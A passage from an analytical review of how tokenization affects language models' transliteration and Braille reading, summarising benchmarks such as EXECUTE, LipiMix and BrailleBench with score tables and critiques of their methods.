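| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 58.4% | 51.3% |
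| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.8% | 39.1% | 27.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.3% | 36.5% | 29.3% |
| Doubao-pro | 33.2% | 18.4% | 15.3% |

(All of o3's scores here are above its overall average of 65.6 per cent, so the paper must weight the tasks differently in the two calculations.)

The order is less regular than Zhao and colleagues suggest. Six of the 31 models did better in Chinese than in English, and Chinese companies developed all six. Several others, including Claude Sonnet 4, did better in Korean than in Chinese. Differences in training text probably explain much of this, because developers in China use more Chinese text. Comparisons between the languages are also rough, because taking apart an English word is a different task from taking apart a Chinese character.

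EXECUTE and TASE measure different skills, which would explain why their results seem to conflict on whether models do better in English. EXECUTE's main tasks involve manipulating whole characters, so it helps a lot when each character has its own token. TASE includes tasks on riddles, shapes and the parts of characters, which depend on knowledge of the script.

### From one script to another

Transliteration, the conversion of text from one script to another, requires a model to keep track of characters, as in EXECUTE, and to know which character in one script corresponds to which in the other. Uncontracted Braille poses the same kind of problem. Researchers usually score transliteration by character error rate, the number of single-character corrections an answer needs divided by the length of the correct text. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the answer is much too long.

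Some errors arise because the script omits information, not because of tokenization. Jewish writers in the medieval Arab world wrote their varieties of Arabic in Hebrew letters. Moreno Gonzalez, Alhafni and Habash (2025), in *A Tale of Two Scripts*, explain that Hebrew has 22 letters and Arabic 28, so writers marked some of the missing sounds with a dot above a Hebrew letter, though inconsistently. If the dot is missing from the name al-Khazari, a letter-by-letter conversion gives "al-Kazari". A reader can correct this by knowing the name, but not from the letters alone.

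Tajik and Farsi, two forms of Persian, differ in a similar way. Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and writes all its vowels, while Farsi uses the Arabic script and usually omits the short ones. Converting Farsi into Tajik therefore requires adding short vowels that are missing from the Farsi text.

### Where tokens and sounds part ways

The word नेपाली, "Nepali", shows how token boundaries can cut across sounds. In Devanagari, which Nepali shares with Hindi, a consonant carries a built-in vowel, and any other vowel is a sign attached to the consonant. The word has three syllables and six code points:

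| Syllable | ne | pā | lī |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | ने | पा | ली |
| Code points | न + े | प + ा | ल + ी |

GPT-2's tokenizer has a rule that stops it from joining letters to punctuation. The rule treats a word as an unbroken run of letters, but Unicode classes Devanagari vowel signs as marks rather than letters. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) point out in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* that the rule therefore cuts नेपाली into six pieces before BPE starts. Three of the five cuts separate a consonant from the vowel in the same syllable. BPE cannot repair these cuts because it only joins symbols within a piece.

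They discovered the problem when they built a tokenizer for English and Nepali and found that adding more Nepali text made no difference. To test this systematically, they raised the share of Nepali in the tokenizer's training text from 5 to 95 per cent. The number of tokens per Nepali word changed by 1.7 per cent with the old rule and by 33.9 per cent with a rule that counts marks as part of the word. When half the text was Nepali, the old rule gave 4.78 tokens per word and the new one gave 1.58.

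GPT-4o's tokenizer already includes marks, which may explain part of its large reduction in tokens for Hindi. But Regmi and colleagues found a letters-only rule in 63.3 per cent of the most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The rule affected all 17 languages they tested whose scripts attach vowels to consonants as marks.

The new rule saves tokens but doesn't make the sounds any more visible. If नेपाली becomes one token, the model no longer receives any boundaries between its syllables. The Latin spelling "nepali" has the same problem, either as one token or in a split such as nep + ali, which cuts the second syllable in two. The correspondence itself could hardly be simpler, because each of the six Latin letters matches one code point:

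| Latin | n | e | p | a | l | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | न | े | प | ा | ल | ी |

A model that reads bytes can learn these six pairs and reuse them in other words, but a model that represents each side as a single token can do this only if it has also learned how both tokens are spelled.

The Latin spelling "kala" can stand for कला, "art", or काला, "black". Its four letters correspond to three code points in कला, because the consonant क already includes its vowel, and to four in काला. Whichever tokenizer is used, only the rest of the sentence can show which word the writer meant.

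### Bytes against subwords

The best direct comparison uses informal Nepali. People often type it in Latin letters on social media, mix it with English and spell it as they like. The word for "it will happen" appears as huncha, hunchha, hunxa and hunachha, among other forms. A byte-level model receives the letters these spellings share, but a subword tokenizer may split each spelling into different tokens.

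*LipiMix* (Sapkota, Giri and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained to convert such text into Devanagari. ByT5 reads and writes bytes, while mT5, from the same family, uses a vocabulary of about 250,000 subwords. Both were trained for 20 rounds on the same sentences and then tested on 500 new social media comments.

| Training and input | ByT5 errors | mT5 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 19,500 sentence pairs, standardised input | 6.03% | 17.45% |
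| 85,870 pairs with extra spelling variants, standardised input | 5.96% | 13.50% |
| 85,870 pairs with extra spelling variants, input left as typed | 7.24% | 18.04% |

These are character error rates. "Standardised" means that a program first replaced known variants with one common spelling, using a dictionary of 92,762 variants.

ByT5 made fewer than half as many errors as mT5 in every row. The extra training variants also helped mT5 far more than ByT5, as one would expect if mT5 had to learn many spellings separately and ByT5 could generalise from shared letters. ByT5's improvement, from 6.03 to 5.96 per cent, is too small to mean anything.

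The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Both models have about 300 million parameters, but mT5 uses a large share of its parameters to store a vector for each of its 250,000 tokens, which leaves fewer for the processing layers. Sapkota and colleagues also tested only the smallest version of each model and did not repeat the training to see how much the results vary.

*A Systematic Benchmark of Machine Transliteration Models for the Tajik-Farsi Language Pair* (Arabov, 2026) found a much larger gap. The table includes mBART, another multilingual subword model, and three smaller models that take single characters as input and were not pretrained.

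| Model | Units | Tajik to Farsi, errors | Farsi to Tajik, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | Bytes | 5% | 9% |
| mBART | Subwords | 38% | 24% |
| mT5 | Subwords | 75% | 75% |
| LSTM, an older type of network | Characters | 14% | 36% |
| Arabov's own transformer | Characters | 42% | 47% |
| Compact transformer | Characters | 245% | 245% |

Arabov concludes that subword tokens are fundamentally unsuited to the task. The mT5 results can't support that conclusion, because Arabov trained all of ByT5 but only a small set of added parameters in mT5. Arabov gave mT5's size as the reason, even though the two models are about equally large. mBART is the fairer comparison, and it still made several times as many errors as ByT5.

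The character-level results suggest that input format alone does not explain good performance. The compact transformer received every letter separately, but its answers were so long and wrong that its error rate was 245 per cent. Arabov's own transformer had almost the same design, with changes to its training and a higher length limit, and did far better. ByT5 benefited from both separate bytes and extensive earlier training on many languages.

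### Large subword models

*Beyond Specialization* (Azam, Sadique and colleagues, 2025) compared several of the largest chatbots with IndicXlit, a specialised model for Indian languages that works on single characters. The models had to convert about 124,000 words from Latin letters into the scripts of ten languages. If subword tokens made accurate transliteration impossible, the chatbots would do badly on this test.

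Averaged over the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 got more words exactly right than IndicXlit in every one of the ten languages except Kannada. In Hindi, it got 64.3 per cent right and IndicXlit 58.0 per cent, with character error rates of 9.5 and 11.6 per cent. GPT-4o also overtook IndicXlit in nine languages after training on about 980,000 word pairs. Two other subword models did worse than IndicXlit in Hindi, with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 getting 51.2 per cent of the words right and Mistral Large 48.9 per cent.

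These results show that a large enough model can overcome the handicap of subword tokenization. They don't establish that subwords are as good as characters for transliteration, because the GPT models are far larger than IndicXlit and have seen far more text. The GPT models also made some mistakes that a specialized character-level model seldom makes. GPT-4o wrote the American place name Fayetteville as "ફayetteville", with a Gujarati first letter and the rest in Latin. In Marathi, it once translated a word instead of transliterating it.

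Azam and colleagues also misspelled 100 words in each language and added stray capitals, as in "loveLl" for "lowell". Byte- and character-level models usually handle odd spellings better, but here IndicXlit got 12 per cent of the Hindi words right, against 30 per cent for GPT-4o and 41 per cent for a specially trained version of GPT-4o. The capitals may have made the test unfair, because IndicXlit supports only 28 Latin characters, too few for both cases of the alphabet.

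Results for dialects depend heavily on the model. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?* (2025), Google's Gemini was the best at writing Tunisian speech in Arabic script, while two open models scored only 0.26 and 0.24 on a measure of overlap with the correct text. The study attributes these low scores to a lack of dialect in the models' training data but did not test whether their tokenizers contributed.

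### Reading kanji aloud

Japanese kanji record meaning more than sound, and many have several readings. Writing a sentence in kana, which represent sounds, therefore requires knowing how to read it. In EXECUTE, models could partly convert kanji into hiragana, one of the two kinds of kana, but none did so perfectly.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (Koriyama, 2026) tested more than 30 language models on 3,000 sentences. The models either converted a whole sentence directly or divided it into words and gave the reading of each, and a program then applied the regular rules of pronunciation. The lowest character error rates were 0.52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, dividing the sentences into words, and 0.53 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, converting them directly. The best conventional program, which uses a dictionary, had a rate of 1.03 per cent.

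Small models were dramatically worse. In the Qwen3.5 family, the error rate of models that divided the sentences fell with each increase in size:

| Parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | 41.9% | 23.0% | 14.2% | 6.3% |

Further training on Japanese text reduced the error rate of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 6.58 to 2.85 per cent. Making a model larger or training it further does not normally change its tokenizer, so most of these errors must have come from a lack of knowledge or skill. Koriyama did not test a byte-level model, which might still do better at a given size.

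But some mistakes were copying errors. One small model changed すべて (subete, "all") to "sabute", although the word was already in kana and needed no conversion.

Other mistakes came from dividing a sentence in the wrong place. 米原発 can be divided as 米 + 原発 ("bei-genpatsu", American nuclear power) or 米原 + 発 ("maibara-hatsu", departing from the town of Maibara). Even a sensible division can produce the wrong reading. 2人, "two people", is read "futari", but models that separated the number from the character for "person" produced "ni-nin", the usual readings of the two parts. The models made these divisions as part of their answers, so the tokenizer was not directly responsible. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 avoided the error when they converted the sentence in one step, and both had lower error rates that way.

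## Tests of Braille text in existing models

Answering a question in Braille requires understanding the words, unlike editing a word in an unfamiliar script. A language model has to recover the words from the Braille cells and work out the answer, and it may also have to write that answer in Braille. Zhang and colleagues tested reading, writing and the two together with BrailleBench, which has 5,570 questions from five public English datasets, each in print, Grade 1 Braille and Grade 2 Braille.

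The GSM8K dataset contains school arithmetic problems, and AIME 2024 contains 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions with five options. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA have questions that need more than one fact, such as which of two people is older. The models had no documents to consult, so even the best answered fewer than half of these questions correctly in print under the standard prompt.

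Liblouis, an open-source Braille translator, produced the Braille by fixed rules, and human experts reviewed the output. Mathematical notation was first converted to plain text, so ¾ became "(3) / (4)". The tests used seven combinations of question and answer format: print to print, print to either grade of Braille, either grade to print, and either grade to itself. The instructions were always in English, and the Braille was in Braille ASCII. The prompts included no solved examples and no key to the Braille code.

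The main tests covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B, and Qwen3 1.7B.

### One problem in two grades

A GSM8K problem about duck eggs shows what the models received. These are parts of it:

| Print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. | `,janet's ducks lay #af eggs per day4` | `,janet's ducks lay #af e7s p} "d4` |
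| She eats three for breakfast every morning | `,she eats three for breakfast every morning` | `,%e eats ?ree = br1kfa/ e morn+` |
| She sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily | `,she sells the remainder at the farmers' market daily` | `,%e sells ! rema9d} at ! f>m}s' m>ket daily` |
| How much in dollars does she make every day | `,how much in dollars does she make every day` | `,h{ m* 9 doll>s does %e make e "d` |

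Janet also bakes with four of the eggs and sells the rest at two dollars each, so the answer is 18.

In Grade 1, only the numbers, capitals and punctuation need decoding, so a good Grade 1 score is weak evidence that a model can decode Braille and no evidence that it can process unusual tokens.

Grade 2 Braille is a real test of tokenization because it uses single characters for groups of letters and whole words. The equals sign means "for", the slash is "st", the plus sign is "ing", the greater-than sign is "ar" and the closing brace is "er". An e by itself means "every". "Farmers" becomes `f>m}s`, which probably isn't a single token in any tokenizer. But the test changes two things at once, because the text is both unfamiliar to the tokenizer and written in a code that the model has to know.

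### Reading Braille

These are the scores for questions in each form with answers in print:

| Model | GSM8K, print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | CommonsenseQA, print | Grade 1 | Grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.3% | 89.8% | 67.9% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.2% | 35.6% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 30.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.1% | 7.3% | about 4% | 80.4% | 8.9% | 4.1% |
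| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 43.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.7% | 13.0% | 7.7% | 83.5% | 57.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.4% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 37.4% | 9.6% | 1.5% |

Across the five datasets, Opus scored an average of 3.5 points lower in Grade 1 Braille than in print, and 34.9 points lower in Grade 2.

The other models' scores in Grade 1 are oddly low for text that is nearly print. In the CommonsenseQA example that Zhang and colleagues publish, the options include "bank", "library" and "mall", which Grade 1 Braille ASCII spells just as print does. A model that copied out one of five such options at random would score about 20 per cent, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.2 per cent. Tokenization can't explain that, since the options are common English words. The wording of the answers might explain it, because under exact-match scoring a correct answer with anything extra attached counts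 as wrong.

Opus scored slightly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA in Grade 1 (49.5 per cent) than in print (46.7 per cent). Zhang and colleagues found that it reasoned before answering 97 per cent of the time in Grade 1 but only 57 per cent of the time in print. When they told it to reason step by step, its print score rose to 56.1 per cent. The standard print scores are therefore a little too low as a baseline. Measured against the step-by-step scores, Opus's average loss in Grade 1 is 4.7 points instead of 3.5.

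Opus also got 23 of the 30 AIME problems right in Grade 2 (76.7 per cent), a higher rate than on school arithmetic. One possible reason is that the models could write up to 4,096 tokens on AIME but only 1,024 on the other datasets. Another is that a model may have seen the print versions with their answers in training, since all five datasets are public. A few readable words could then be enough for it to recognise a problem.

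### Empty answers

Opus often returned nothing when the question was in Grade 2, and Zhang and colleagues scored empty answers as zero. In this table, the score on answered questions is the overall score divided by the share of questions that got any answer.

| Dataset | Grade 2 score | Empty answers | Grade 2 score on answered questions | Grade 1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.9% | 12.1% | 77% | 89.8% |
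| AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 20.0% | 96% | 90.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.6% | 54.7% | 76% | 86.9% |
| HotpotQA | 12.0% | 64.9% | 34% | 38.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 6.9% | 71.6% | 24% | 49.5% |

Opus's score on CommonsenseQA fell from 86.9 to 34.6 per cent in Grade 2 (contracted) Braille, mostly because answers were missing. Only about 11 per cent of its answers were wrong rather than missing. Accuracy on the answered questions may overstate Opus's ability, since it may have answered mainly the easy ones, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA a large gap remains even among answered questions. Still, with so many answers missing, it is hard to treat 34.6 per cent as a measure of how well Opus reads contracted Braille.

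The output limit is an obvious possible cause of the empty answers, but it fits the evidence poorly. Opus tended to write out its decoding before it answered, and its non-empty answers on CommonsenseQA were about 20 times as long in Grade 2 as in print. (Llama 3.3 70B wrote *less* in Grade 2 than in print, so it apparently did not try to decode the text in writing.) However, an answer that reaches the limit normally breaks off partway and is not empty, unless hidden reasoning has already used up the allowance. GSM8K also had the fewest empty answers of the four datasets with the 1,024-token limit, even though its answers were the longest.

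A safety filter could also be responsible. Grade 2 Braille ASCII looks a lot like enciphered text, which can look like an attempt to get a forbidden request past a model's safeguards. Zhang and colleagues say that companies' interfaces show neither how a tokenizer split the text nor whether a filter was triggered, and they present the causes as hypotheses.

Some of this information is available for Claude models. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* states that every successful response includes a code for why it ended, with different values for a refusal, the output limit and a natural end. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusal code is available from the Claude 4 models onwards, which includes both Claude models in BrailleBench. Anyone who reran the Grade 2 questions and kept these codes could find out whether Opus reached the output limit, was stopped by a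 filter or ended its response naturally.

### Writing Braille

For the writing tests, Zhang and colleagues asked questions in print and requested answers in Braille. Words are a poor test of this. One CommonsenseQA question asks where a revolving door serves as a security measure, and the answer, "bank", is the same string in print, Grade 1 and Grade 2, so a model that ignores the instruction and answers in English is marked correct. Haiku may have done this when it scored 75.3 per cent in Grade 1 and 72.5 per cent in Grade 2, well ahead of Opus at 55.0 and 46.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't always tell lower-case English from Grade 1, and they rely more on numbers and contracted words.

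Numbers show whether a model is writing Braille, because 18 in UEB is `#ah`, while a plain 18 in Braille ASCII would appear on a Braille display as a comma and a question mark. On GSM8K, Opus got 91.7 per cent right in Grade 1 and 86.0 per cent in Grade 2. Haiku got 5.0 and 0.1 per cent, and none of the other four models got above 6.1 per cent in Grade 1. All six could solve most of these problems in print, so nearly all of the drop in their scores came from errors in writing down numbers.

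Merged or fragmented tokens are unlikely to explain that failure. Writing 18 in Braille requires only a number sign and two letters, all ordinary keyboard characters, but the model must have learned the rule and apply it when needed.

Some results are strange. On CommonsenseQA questions written in Grade 1, Opus scored 86.9 per cent with answers in print but 23.3 per cent with answers in Grade 1, even though the correct answer is usually the same string in both. Opus knew the answers and could spell them, so the more likely causes are the format of its replies, missing answers or the scoring. On AIME, it did better when both the question and the answer were in Grade 1 (73.3 per cent) than when only the answer was (43.3 per cent), even though the first task includes the second.

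### Requests entirely in Braille

Because a Braille user might well write the whole request in Braille, Zhang and colleagues also put the instructions into Braille for a smaller set of 100 questions from each dataset and the 30 from AIME. This removed the English sentence that identified the kind of Braille. They used the same set to compare notations and to test a key, with every model except the smallest Qwen.

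When both the instruction and the problem were in Grade 1 Braille, Opus fell from 89 to 73 per cent on GSM8K but stayed at 90 per cent on AIME. When both were in Grade 2, it fell from 63 to 44 per cent on GSM8K and from 76.7 per cent to zero on AIME. The AIME problems had not changed, and their tokens had changed little. Opus lost all 23 correct answers because the instruction had changed. It may have failed to understand the task, put its answer outside the box where the scoring software looked for it, or given no answer.

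Haiku depended on the English instruction even in Grade 1, where it fell from 34 to 5 per cent on GSM8K.

### The same cells in three notations

Braille ASCII, Unicode Braille and dot numbers can represent the same cells, so a model with a general ability to process Braille should handle all three.

| Print | Braille ASCII | Unicode Braille | Dot numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ducks (either grade) | `ducks` | ⠙⠥⠉⠅⠎ | 145 136 14 13 234 |
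| three (Grade 2) | `?ree` | ⠹⠗⠑⠑ | 1456 1235 15 15 |

None of the five models handled all three Braille formats. The table gives scores for Grade 1 questions, with the Braille ASCII score first and the Unicode Braille score second. All scores for dot numbers on these three datasets were zero.

| Model | CommonsenseQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% / 0% | 43% / 0% | 53% / 0% |
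| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% / 19% | 36% / 24% | 34% / 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% / 2% | 18% / 2% | 22% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 13% / 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% / 23% | 11% / 5% | 23% / 6% |

Models do best on Grade 1 Braille ASCII, which reuses English tokens, and worse on Unicode Braille, which the tokenizer splits into bytes. Tokenization may explain the difference, but a model can also score well on Grade 1 Braille ASCII without having learned Braille.

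Grade 2 is a fairer comparison because neither version looks like ordinary print. Haiku's advantage with Braille ASCII largely disappeared in this test. It scored 10 per cent in Braille ASCII and 11 per cent in Unicode on HotpotQA, 11 per cent in both on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 20 per cent in Braille ASCII and 9 per cent in Unicode on CommonsenseQA. With 100 questions per dataset, differences of a few points are not meaningful. Opus still scored far higher in Braille ASCII, but only because its Unicode scores were all zero.

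Haiku's scores in Unicode Braille are the most informative in the table. On HotpotQA, it got 24 per cent right in Unicode Grade 1, compared with 26.4 per cent in print on the full set of 1,500 questions. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. Haiku could also have answered questions such as "Who is older, A or B?" by reading only the two names and guessing, but it would still have had to read the names. A commercial model with an ordinary tokenizer can therefore read at least some Unicode Braille without special preparation.

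Length doesn't explain the results either. With Qwen's tokenizer, a word takes about as many tokens in dot numbers as in fully split Unicode, yet Qwen3 32B scored 23 per cent on CommonsenseQA in Unicode and zero in dot numbers. Rare tokens aren't the cause either, since digits are among the most common tokens in training data. The model probably saw too few examples of Braille written as dot numbers. People post Unicode Braille online, often next to its translation, but hardly anyone writes sentences as lists of dot numbers.

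Llama 3.3 70B's results in EXECUTE suggest the same thing. The model could edit English written in Amharic characters without decoding them. The Unicode Braille task required decoding, and the model scored between zero and 2 per cent.

Unfamiliar characters can greatly reduce accuracy in models with very different tokenizers. *TokSuite* (2025) compared models with different tokenizers on English questions written in decorative letters, such as letters in circles or with doubled strokes. Accuracy fell by an average of 60 per cent of its original value with GPT-2's tokenizer, 63 per cent with Qwen3's and 58 per cent with ByT5's, which reads single bytes. It fell by only 9 per cent with XGLM's, which first turns decorative letters into plain ones by a standard Unicode conversion. Braille has no such conversion, because a cell's meaning depends on the language and the grade of Braille.

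### Why Opus scored zero

Opus was the best of the five models in Braille ASCII, but it scored zero in Unicode Braille on every dataset in both grades. Haiku, a weaker model from the same company, scored above zero on at least one of the Unicode Braille tests.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.8 may use different tokenizers. Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Opus 4.7 that produces 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text. Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to change tokenizer, as far as Willison could tell (*Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, 2026), so Haiku 4.5 would still use the old one. According to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide by the vendor Morph, Opus 4.8 uses the new one.

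A moderately longer input should not make a model fail completely, though. A model that reads badly still gets a few questions right, as Llama 3.3 did, but Opus got none out of 430 in each grade. That looks more like the result of a filter, empty answers, or characters that never reached the model in usable form. Anthropic added new safeguards to Opus 4.7 that block requests resembling high-risk cybersecurity work. These are one possible reason Opus and Haiku differed, but there is no direct evidence that Braille triggered them.

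The zeros are not good evidence about tokenization until someone runs two simple checks. Asking Opus to copy a line of Unicode Braille would show whether it receives the cells at all. Anthropic's token counter, which accepts any Claude model, would show how many tokens each model uses for them.

### Letters, numbers, words and sentences

Zhang and colleagues also dropped the questions and simply asked the models to turn Braille into English. Each model got 446 items, from single characters to sentences. These are the main results, with punctuation errors ignored in the sentences:

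| Model | Numbers (Grade 1) | Words spelled out (Grade 1) | The same words contracted (Grade 2) | Sentences (Grade 1) | Sentences (Grade 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97% | 98% | 72% | 88% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 100% | 35% | 70% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 98% | 23% | 56% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 88% | 9% | 46% | 4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37% | 100% | 16% | 72% | 4% |

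The second column of scores mostly measures copying, since the right answer to `three` is "three". Numbers are the part of Grade 1 that a model can't copy, and only Opus could read them. This accounts for much of the sharp drop in scores on Grade 1 arithmetic. Llama 3.3 could read "ducks lay" and "eggs per day", but if it didn't know that `#af` is 16, it couldn't get the right answer.

Punctuation caused a surprising number of errors. When it counted towards the score, Opus got only 40 per cent of Grade 1 sentences exactly right, and Llama 3.3 only 8 per cent. Like numbers, punctuation marks appear as other characters, with a full stop shown as 4 and a question mark as 8, so copying these characters unchanged gives the wrong answer.

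In Grade 2, errors on single words add up over a sentence. If Opus reads each contracted word correctly 72 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get a sentence with four such words right 27 per cent of the time. Its actual score was 28 per cent. It still solved about two thirds of the arithmetic problems in Grade 2, most of which run to several sentences, so it must often have found the answer from an imperfect reading. A model can usually solve an arithmetic problem from a few numbers and nouns, but it needs the names to answer a question about two people.

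On single characters in Grade 2, Haiku fell from 90 to 18 per cent, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 70 to 82 per cent. This may be because a lone letter can stand for a word in Grade 2. If the expected answer to "c" was the letter, a model that expanded it to "can" would be marked wrong, while one that had not learned the contraction and copied the letter would be marked right.

### Supplying the key

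If models fail because they don't know the code, a key should help. Zhang and colleagues put one at the start of the prompt, listing the letters, the signs for capitals and numbers, the punctuation and the common contractions. The question stayed exactly as it was. These are the GSM8K scores:

| Model | Grade 1 | Grade 1 with key | Grade 2 | Grade 2 with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 97% | 63% | 30% |
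| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% | 73% | 9% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 46% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 11% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 14% | 47% | 7% | 13% |

This is the best evidence in BrailleBench on whether the tokenizer causes the low scores. The key does not change the tokens of the question, yet Haiku's score more than doubled in Grade 1 and rose fivefold in Grade 2. The tokens evidently contained enough information to solve the additional problems, and the key supplied the missing meaning of the symbols.

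In Grade 1, the key probably helped the models mainly to read numbers. It helped little on datasets where numbers matter less. Haiku went from 36 to 39 per cent on HotpotQA, and Qwen3 32B dropped from 54 to 37 per cent on CommonsenseQA.

The key can't help as much in Grade 2, because the meaning of a contraction depends on its position. For the smaller models, it also doesn't account for most of the gap between Braille and print. Llama 3.1 8B gained almost nothing from the key. Tokens that are hard to work with and a general weakness at applying rules over a long text could both be part of the reason.

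Opus is again the exception. In Grade 2, adding the key cut its score by more than half on GSM8K, from 76.7 to 6.7 per cent on AIME, and from 32 to 2 per cent on CommonsenseQA. The key listed correct meanings, so it can't have removed Opus's knowledge of Braille. Opus may have decoded in more detail and run out of room for an answer, or the added table of symbols may have made the prompt look even more like a cipher to a filter. Zhang and colleagues report the share of empty answers only for the main tests, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from empty answers.

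### Korean Braille

Abdullah (2026), in *I'm Sorry, but I Can't Help with Braille*, tested leading models on translation between Korean and Braille in both directions, using a human-annotated dataset. Without training for the task, the models produced consistently poor and unstable translations that differed substantially from human judgements.

Abdullah takes these results as a sign of "missing Braille-aware tokenization" and of a weak connection between Korean and Braille patterns. The evidence doesn't separate these two explanations. The study compares large general models with a small one trained on the same data, and such models differ in size, training and tokenizer. Testing the tokenizer's effect would require changing only the tokenizer. Models that had seen very little Korean Braille would probably also translate it poorly.

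Korean Braille spells out each syllable in its component letters, and even the best model in EXECUTE often split Korean syllables wrongly. So the tokenizer may well matter on the Korean side of the translation, regardless of how it affects the Braille.

Conventional software handles the task far better. Digital Today reports that K-Braille, a program from the Korean university KAIST, reached 100.0 per cent compliance with the rules of Korean Braille and matched the correct transcription more closely than the official program did. For English, liblouis converts print to Braille and back, although it too can make mistakes with contractions when converting Braille back to print. A chatbot for Braille readers could put a program like this between the user and the model, so that the model processes only print.

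### Mathematical Braille

The arithmetic in BrailleBench is easy to write on one line, but other mathematics uses fractions, roots and exponents, for which Braille has several competing codes. *The Current State of AI for Conversion of Mathematics* (Groß, Soiffer and Soiffer, 2026) tested how well leading commercial and open models convert two of these codes, UEB and Nemeth, to and from MathML, the standard markup for formulas on web pages. Nemeth is an older American code made for mathematics.

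The best configuration, which used thousands of examples, reached 92 per cent accuracy in both directions for Nemeth code and lower accuracy for UEB. Groß and colleagues attach some caveats to the figures but conclude that technical Braille translation is close to usable.

The models could not have reached 92 per cent if tokenization made Braille unreadable to them. The gap between Nemeth code and UEB has several possible explanations. In Braille ASCII, Nemeth digits appear as ordinary digits and UEB digits appear as letters, so 16 is `#16` in Nemeth and `#af` in UEB. If the tests used Braille ASCII, the Nemeth numbers would have been more familiar to the models. The models may also have seen more Nemeth code in training, or UEB may be harder to convert because it uses the same cells for ordinary text and for mathematics.

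### Newer models

Opus 4.8 was the strongest model in BrailleBench, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones. *Learning to Read Braille* tests two newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it uses photographs, where a model can fail because it misses a dot. Its scores therefore can't show whether newer models are better at Braille text, or whether Opus 5.5 still leaves Grade 2 questions unanswered.

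## Experiments that train models to read Braille

When Zhang and colleagues put a key to the Braille code in the prompt, it helped some language models, which suggests that those models knew too little Braille. Training can teach far more of the code than a key can. If a model that still uses subword tokens learns to read Braille, then those tokens do not make Braille unreadable. But several of the experiments changed both the tokens and the training data, so it is unclear which change produced a high score.

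### Giving each cell its own token

Vocabulary extension adds new tokens to a finished model. *Vision-Braille* used it to teach Qwen3-8B to turn Chinese Braille into Chinese characters. The procedure has three steps:

1. The developers add the 63 non-blank Braille cells to the tokenizer's list. The tokenizer now picks out these cells before it splits the rest of the text, so ⠉ becomes one token instead of two or three byte tokens.
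2. They add 63 rows to the embedding table, one for each cell. These rows contain nothing from the model's original training.
3. They train the model on pairs of Braille and Chinese texts. Each time the model gives the correct next character too low a probability, training adjusts the new rows along with the rest of the model.

The new tokens make the input much shorter. The longer training passages in *Vision-Braille* averaged 963 tokens of Braille. Without the new tokens, a passage of that length could have needed nearly 2,900, because each Braille cell takes three bytes, and the training setup allowed only 2,048.

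The drawback is that the model has to learn the new vectors from the Braille data alone. prasanthmj added 64 tokens with random vectors to T5-small and trained it on 25,138 pairs of Grade 2 Braille and English, before switching to a byte-level model that did learn the task. T5-small produced phrases such as "the project gutenberg ebook of" whatever Braille it received. These phrases came from the headers of the books in its training text. It got none of 42 samples from a children's Braille book right. prasanthmj thinks 25,000 examples were too few to train the random vectors properly. The model's small size, only 60 million parameters, may also have been a problem.

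Software can also fail to recognize added tokens. *MT5-Small-FT-Chinese-Braille*, the information page for an earlier model from the Vision-Braille project, warns users not to load the faster version of its tokenizer, which outputs "unknown" tokens.

### Scores on Chinese Braille

Chinese Braille records sounds rather than characters. A character takes up to three cells, for the initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and the tone. Writers leave out up to 90 per cent of the tones, and the syllable "yi" alone matches more than a hundred common characters. A reader therefore needs context to tell which character a writer meant, even after reading every cell correctly.

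*Vision-Braille* trained its model in four stages:

1. sentences with all their tones
2. longer passages with all their tones
3. passages with fewer and fewer tones, down to 10 per cent
4. three more rounds on passages with 10 per cent of the tones

The sentences came from news media, and software converted them to Braille. The passages came from Braille books, and those used for testing kept 10 per cent of their tones. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure, from 0 to 100, how many short sequences a translation shares with a correct version.

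| Model | Sentences | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1.13 | 0.01 |
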